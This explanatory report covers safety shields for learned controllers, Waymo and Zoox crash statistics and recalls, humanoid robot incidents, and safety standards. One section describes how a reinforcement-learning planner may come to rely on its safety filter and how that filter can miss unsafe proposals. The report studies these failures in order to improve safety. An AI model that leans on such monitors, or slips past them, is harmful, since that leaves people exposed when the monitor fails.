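Pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails completed all 14 planned tests and kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. When a pilot kept pushing against the altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently as control alternated between the pilot and the safeguard. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to.

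The g-force overshoot is a mild version of the wet-road problem, since a small error in the safeguard's model let the aircraft go slightly past its limit. These flights also had a human pilot at the controls, not a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a test with a neural-network controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. The safeguard steered a model of the X-62A away from another aircraft.

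### Whether a planner comes to rely on its shield

A planner trained with a shield may learn to depend on it. Suppose a car earns reward for speed and its shield always brakes in time during training. If the only penalty for an intervention is the lost time, training does little to teach the planner to brake for a stationary van by itself. If the shield then brakes too late on a wet road, the planner won't have already started braking.

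According to Wu and colleagues, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the best return a single agent can achieve. Wu and colleagues extend the argument to two competing players. If neither player can gain by changing strategy in the game with filters, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. Both results concern the actions that come out of the filter, so the planner could propose very dangerous actions without contradicting either proof.

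Training with a shield can teach the planner to avoid triggering it, but this depends on the method. In Banerjee and colleagues' method, every rejected proposal receives a large penalty, and the planner also learns from the recovery actions that the search finds. In the tasks with rotating gates, interventions fell steadily as training continued. With the ordinary shield, they often rose, because the policy explored less and headed more directly toward the goal and the obstacles in the way.

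Wu and colleagues use no such penalty, but they compared training with a filter to adding one after training. The table shows simulated results for their method and two of the alternatives. In the symmetric game, each robot tries to reach the other's line. The other game has an attacker and a defender, as in the hardware tests.

| Training | Filter during test | Symmetric game: won | Symmetric: no violation | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: no violation |
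|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Yes | 77% | 90% | 78% | 88% |
| Episodes end at a violation | No | 56% | 84% | 68% | 70% |
| Episodes end at a violation | Yes | 51% | 88% | 46% | 69% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 37% | 69% | 63% | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 45% | 92% | 50% | 76% |

Adding the filter after training made both alternatives safer in the symmetric game. In the game of attack and defence, it made only one of them safer and lowered their win rates by 22 and 14 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter sometimes propose unsafe actions repeatedly, so the filter keeps interrupting them. This is a strong argument for training with the filter that the robot will use. But the comparison doesn't include their own policies with the filter switched off, so it can't show whether those policies learned to be safe or only to work well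 with a filter.

Reducing the need for interventions is still valuable, because every unsafe proposal is another chance for the shield to fail. Suppose a planner makes one unsafe proposal an hour over a car's 5,000 hours of operation, and the shield misses one in 10,000. The expected number of missed proposals is 0.5. If the planner made only one unsafe proposal every ten hours, the expected number would be 0.05.

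This calculation assumes the shield's failures are unrelated to the planner's. If one unsafe proposal in 100 occurs because the sensors missed a pedestrian, a shield that uses the same sensors will approve all 50 of them. Training with the shield wouldn't reveal the problem if the simulator always supplied the correct positions. Engineers can look for it by testing the planner in simulation with the shield switched off, then testing both together with the same sensor errors.

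## Robots and vehicles among people

Most of the safeguards described so far end by stopping the machine. But a stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance on a busy street, and some robots fall over without power.

### When stopping is dangerous

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance. If its joints lock while it is leaning slightly, it topples roughly like an upside-down pendulum. After t seconds, its lean is

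θ₀ cosh(t√(g/l)),

where θ₀ is the lean at the start, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and l is the height of the robot's centre of mass. With l = 1 metre and θ₀ = 1 degree, the robot leans by 30 degrees after 1.3 seconds. If it is 1.7 metres tall and falls like a rigid rod, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

An emergency button that immediately cuts a legged robot's power protects people from its arms but not from its fall. It is usually better for the robot to crouch or sit down before switching off. But this requires a clear patch of floor and a working battery, motors and controller, one of which may be the part that failed.

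A car can stay still without power, but where it stops matters. During power outages in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road in Wuhan, China. Stopping may well be the safest response for a single car that can't resolve a situation, but a hundred cars stopping at once can block roads that emergency services need. Engineers therefore have to judge a fallback for the whole fleet as well as for each car.

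Abrupt stops can also hurt people. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared for debris that isn't there. A driver one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard will still hit it at about 11 metres per second (39 km/h). A TechCrunch investigation, summarised by Engadget, used data from the US workplace safety agency and found dozens of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Amazon's Zoox in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. The data are incomplete, and an injury rate can't be calculated without knowing how many hours these drivers spent in the cars.

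A stopped vehicle can also be dangerous when it starts moving again. Zoox recalled software in 2025 because a stopped car might, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A monitor that treats every stationary car as safe would miss this hazard.

### Which deployed machines use reinforcement learning

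Companies disclose only part of how they train their machines, so the safety records of robotaxis and robots can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The clearest public case of its use is in walking. In *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Boston Dynamics explains that its four-legged robot Spot uses a policy trained in simulation to adjust a conventional controller, which then computes the leg movements. The policy helps Spot stay on its feet, a task that lasts a second or two, but doesn't plan where Spot goes.

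Much of the public evidence on driving comes from research. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), many of them at Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning and trained on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. The method reduced failures in the most difficult scenes by over 38%. They tested it in simulation, and companies may or may not use their published methods in the vehicles that carry their passengers.

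The recall reports discussed below, on school buses, floods, construction zones and smoke, don't mention reinforcement learning, so they don't show that it caused those faults. They are still useful here because any planner that runs on thousands of cars, however it was built, has to handle the same streets and needs the same kinds of fallback and evidence.

### Robotaxi crash rates

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The table shows its results beside Waymo's own.

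| Source | Driverless distance | Comparison group | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 50 million miles, 2021–2024, four cities | Human drivers in the same areas and years | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | The same | The same | Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | 270 million miles to June 2026, five metropolitan areas | Average human crash rate in those areas | Injury crashes | 82% fewer |
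| Waymo | The same | The same | Crashes with a serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |

Robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes, so their crash counts are hard to compare. The IIHS researchers read the reports of 736 robotaxi crashes and judged that 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, which according to Smart Cities Dive comes to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

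How the researchers read the crash reports also adds some uncertainty. If they left out too many Waymo crashes because they thought people would not have reported them, Waymo's rate is too low. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that around half of all human crashes go unreported, including some that the law requires drivers to report, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The result also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

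Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, so sudden braking doesn't seem to have caused many rear-end crashes. But these data wouldn't include a passenger who gets whiplash from hard braking without a collision.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the study. Waymo's driverless service didn't use freeways in those years, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so they have fewer people in them to be injured, which can lower the injury rate even if they drive no better than humans.

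Waymo's own figures cover over five times the distance, but the most impressive one rests on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Chance could easily have made that three a one or an eight, so the data fit a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The figure for all injury crashes is more certain. Waymo reports 841 fewer, which implies about 185 where people would have had more than 1,000. The distance is still too short to compare deaths, since human drivers would have caused only about three at the rate of one per 160 million km used earlier.

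There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets they serve. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies, because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

### The same mistake in many cars

In the same period, Waymo and Zoox recalled their fleets several times. In each case below, the software had handled an unusual scene badly. The companies give their own accounts in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025) on school buses, 26E026 (2026) on floods, 26E035 (2026) on construction zones and 26E044 (2026) on smoke. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the latest recall in the table.

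| Scene and date of report | Cars | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 (Waymo) | Cars stopped, then drove on while the bus still showed its stop signals | Software update |
| Floods, May 2026 | 3,791 (Waymo) | A car detected deep water, slowed down and drove in | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final remedy |
| Construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 (Waymo) | Cars passed closure signs or drove between cones into closed freeway lanes | Software update and operational changes |
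| Smoke, July 2026 | 105 (Zoox) | A car entered a fire scene hidden by smoke and braked hard | Software update |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 (Waymo) | Cars entered closed lanes again | No freeway driving for now |

The flood recall shows that better perception would not solve every safety problem. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down when it needed to stop. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the empty car ended up in a creek and that crews recovered it four days later.

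The school-bus fault came from a software update that Waymo released in August 2025, which introduced a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no such trouble before. After the update, the feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The first known case was on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the software. Waymo identified the problem in October and finished updating every car on 17 November. By then the police had issued 12 citations, though there were no collisions.

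A component can therefore become unsafe when something it depends on changes, even if the component itself stays the same. Tests of the new prediction method would probably have measured its average accuracy, which may well have been higher than the old method's.

The repair didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The car detected its uncertainty and requested help, as a good fallback should, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. Five human drivers also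 passed the bus. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, and found that most of the reported incidents came after the repair, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The construction-zone errors in Waymo's report came in clusters, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If these 13 errors had fallen independently over the 38 days, the chance of seven or more on one day would be less than one in a million. The cars share their software, and on 18 May seven of them met similar closures in the San Francisco Bay Area and made the same error. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

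Shared software also makes repairs quick. In June, Waymo updated every affected car within two weeks, and no one could correct thousands of human drivers that fast. But a quick repair can be incomplete. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, again without collisions or injuries. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else.

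Some of these scenes depend on conventions that only people share. In a traffic break, police cars slow all the traffic behind them. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass the police cars during a traffic break, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo's other recall on 30 November concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Self-play in a simulator like Gigaflow wouldn't teach a policy such signals, so engineers would have to add them to the simulator or train the policy on recordings of people.

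### Low crash rates and repeated failures

The crash statistics and the recalls can both be right. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 100,000 km, drives into it half the time, and crashes in one of every 100 cases where it drives in. This adds one crash per 20 million km, which raises the IIHS rate of one crash per 1.26 million km by only about 6%, so the car would still crash far less often than people do. Yet over the roughly 435 million km in Waymo's own figures, the fleet would drive into about 2,200 closed lanes.

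Crash statistics also leave out many failures, such as when a car blocks a fire engine or passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA spoke of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers (Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026)).

The two kinds of evidence also cover partly different driving. The IIHS study includes no driverless freeway trips, because Waymo did not offer them until 2025. An older copy of the company's safety page compares Waymo's cars with human drivers on surface streets. The good record in cities is therefore little reassurance about freeways.

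Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge robotaxis by data over millions of miles, not by a single viral video. That seems right for judging whether more robotaxis would reduce injuries in a city. Accident counts can mislead when a fleet is growing. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while the crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

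But the average crash rate is a poor guide to the risk people face in unusual scenes. A road worker behind a row of cones gains little from a low crash rate at ordinary junctions. The repeated entries into closed lanes also show that a specific error persists after an attempt to fix it, which a single crash cannot show. It makes sense to use the average to decide whether a fleet should operate at all, and to use the failures to decide where it should operate.

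Individual crashes are harder to interpret. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school, and Waymo reported minor injuries (NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026)). An attentive human driver might have hit the child too. It matters more whether the car had slowed down enough for a street where children might be hidden from view, which can't be determined by comparing average crash rates.

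### Incidents with humanoid robots

Legged robots have no comparable record, because the known incidents come from news reports and videos, with no count of the hours these robots spend among people. In June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, kicked a small boy in the stomach when he leaned in. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) also describes a G1 that injured a child in March by swinging its arm during a dance, and a robot at a sports event that left its track and hit a spectator.

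*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". This is plausible, and it makes the incident more worrying, because a robot can run its routine correctly and still hit anyone who steps into its path. Robots like this one carry out programmed moves, and Lim notes that they are still poor at recognising and avoiding sudden changes around them. Nothing in these reports indicates that a learned planner selected the kick.

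A safeguard would have been difficult to add at that moment because the robot was turning on one leg, and freezing might have made it fall on the boy. Keeping spectators several metres away would have been simpler and more reliable than any monitor on the robot.

### Hazards that appear many steps later

A robot that handles objects can create a danger long before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a kitchen robot puts a glass bottle too close to the edge of a shelf. Forty seconds later, it shuts the cupboard door, and the bottle falls on someone. Each movement looks harmless on its own, and a monitor that checks only two seconds ahead would have approved putting the bottle there. A planner with a ten-second effective horizon would also have given the fall very little weight.

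Kim and colleagues describe a typical problem of long manipulation tasks, in which an early mistake can have no effect until a later contact. They therefore take safety to include not only avoiding collisions and excessive force, but also keeping the steps in the right order, checking that each step's conditions hold, and recognising when the robot should no longer continue by itself. They also include misunderstood instructions, since a robot may carry out the wrong task flawlessly.

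One remedy is to check the scene after every subtask. If each of 20 subtasks has a 1% chance of leaving a hazard behind, the chance of at least one by the end is 18%. A check that catches nine out of ten hazards reduces this to about 2%. However, it can catch only what the robot's sensors can detect at that point. A bottle near an edge is visible, but a loose lid looks the same as a tight one until the robot lifts the jar by it.

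These hazards are usually easy to undo if the robot notices them early, because it can move the bottle back. The survey finds that methods for deciding when an uncertain robot should intervene or ask for help are still immature, and that manipulation has too few safety benchmarks. A benchmark that ends when the robot has put the bottle away would record a success even if the bottle was in an unsafe place.

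### Standards and laws

Standards for automated driving increasingly call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case suits learned planners better than a fixed checklist does, because developers have to state which conditions they rely on and what would show that their argument is wrong.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as the car that detected the flood and drove into it. Engineers sort scenes by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them, and try to reduce the number of hazardous scenes, both known and unknown. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including training data and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status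 than a full ISO standard.

The UN's proposed regulation on automated driving systems would make much of this a condition for approval. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026. Manufacturers would need a safety case, an audited safety management system, and a way to monitor their vehicles in use and report problems.

The United States relies more on action after a failure, which is why so much of the evidence above comes from recalls. NHTSA wants to complete competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's term ends (Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*). In April 2026, California adopted rules that let its DMV restrict part of a driverless service, as with the freeway ban, and let the police cite companies for traffic violations (Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026)).

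The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, will apply to robots in Europe. It requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear how this applies to a network that the manufacturer retrains and freezes before each release, since such a network doesn't evolve by itself on the robot.

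Balancing robots fit existing standards poorly, because cutting the power does not make them safe. The International Organization for Standardization is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that humanoid research has been slow to adopt the relevant standards. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with software security or regulation.

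### Rules for a policy that keeps changing

Requirements about a company's procedures remain useful no matter how often it retrains its policy. For example, Waymo found the school-bus fault partly because it monitored its cars in use. Limits on where and when a machine may operate also remain useful after retraining. So do requirements for a separate shield, as long as the shield stays the same and the assumptions about its surroundings still hold.

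Requirements that concern one fixed version fit much less well. A certificate based on a track test applies to the policy tested, and the distance driven before an update is only partial evidence about the updated version. Rules that require engineers to trace each safety requirement to a particular part of the design are also difficult to apply, because no identifiable part of a neural network makes a vehicle stop for school buses. Repeating only the tests for what engineers meant to change is also not enough, as that recall shows.

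Releasing each version to a small part of the fleet first would limit the damage. Suppose a fleet stops for 20 school buses a day, and a new version wrongly drives on in 10% of cases. If all the cars receive it, they illegally pass about 28 buses in two weeks. If only 5% of the cars receive it, they meet 14 buses in that time and illegally pass one or two on average. There is a 77% chance that at least one failure occurs and alerts the engineers. A scene that the whole fleet meets only once a month would almost certainly not come up in such a trial. Engineers would have to think of that scene themselves and stage it on a track or in simulation before every release.
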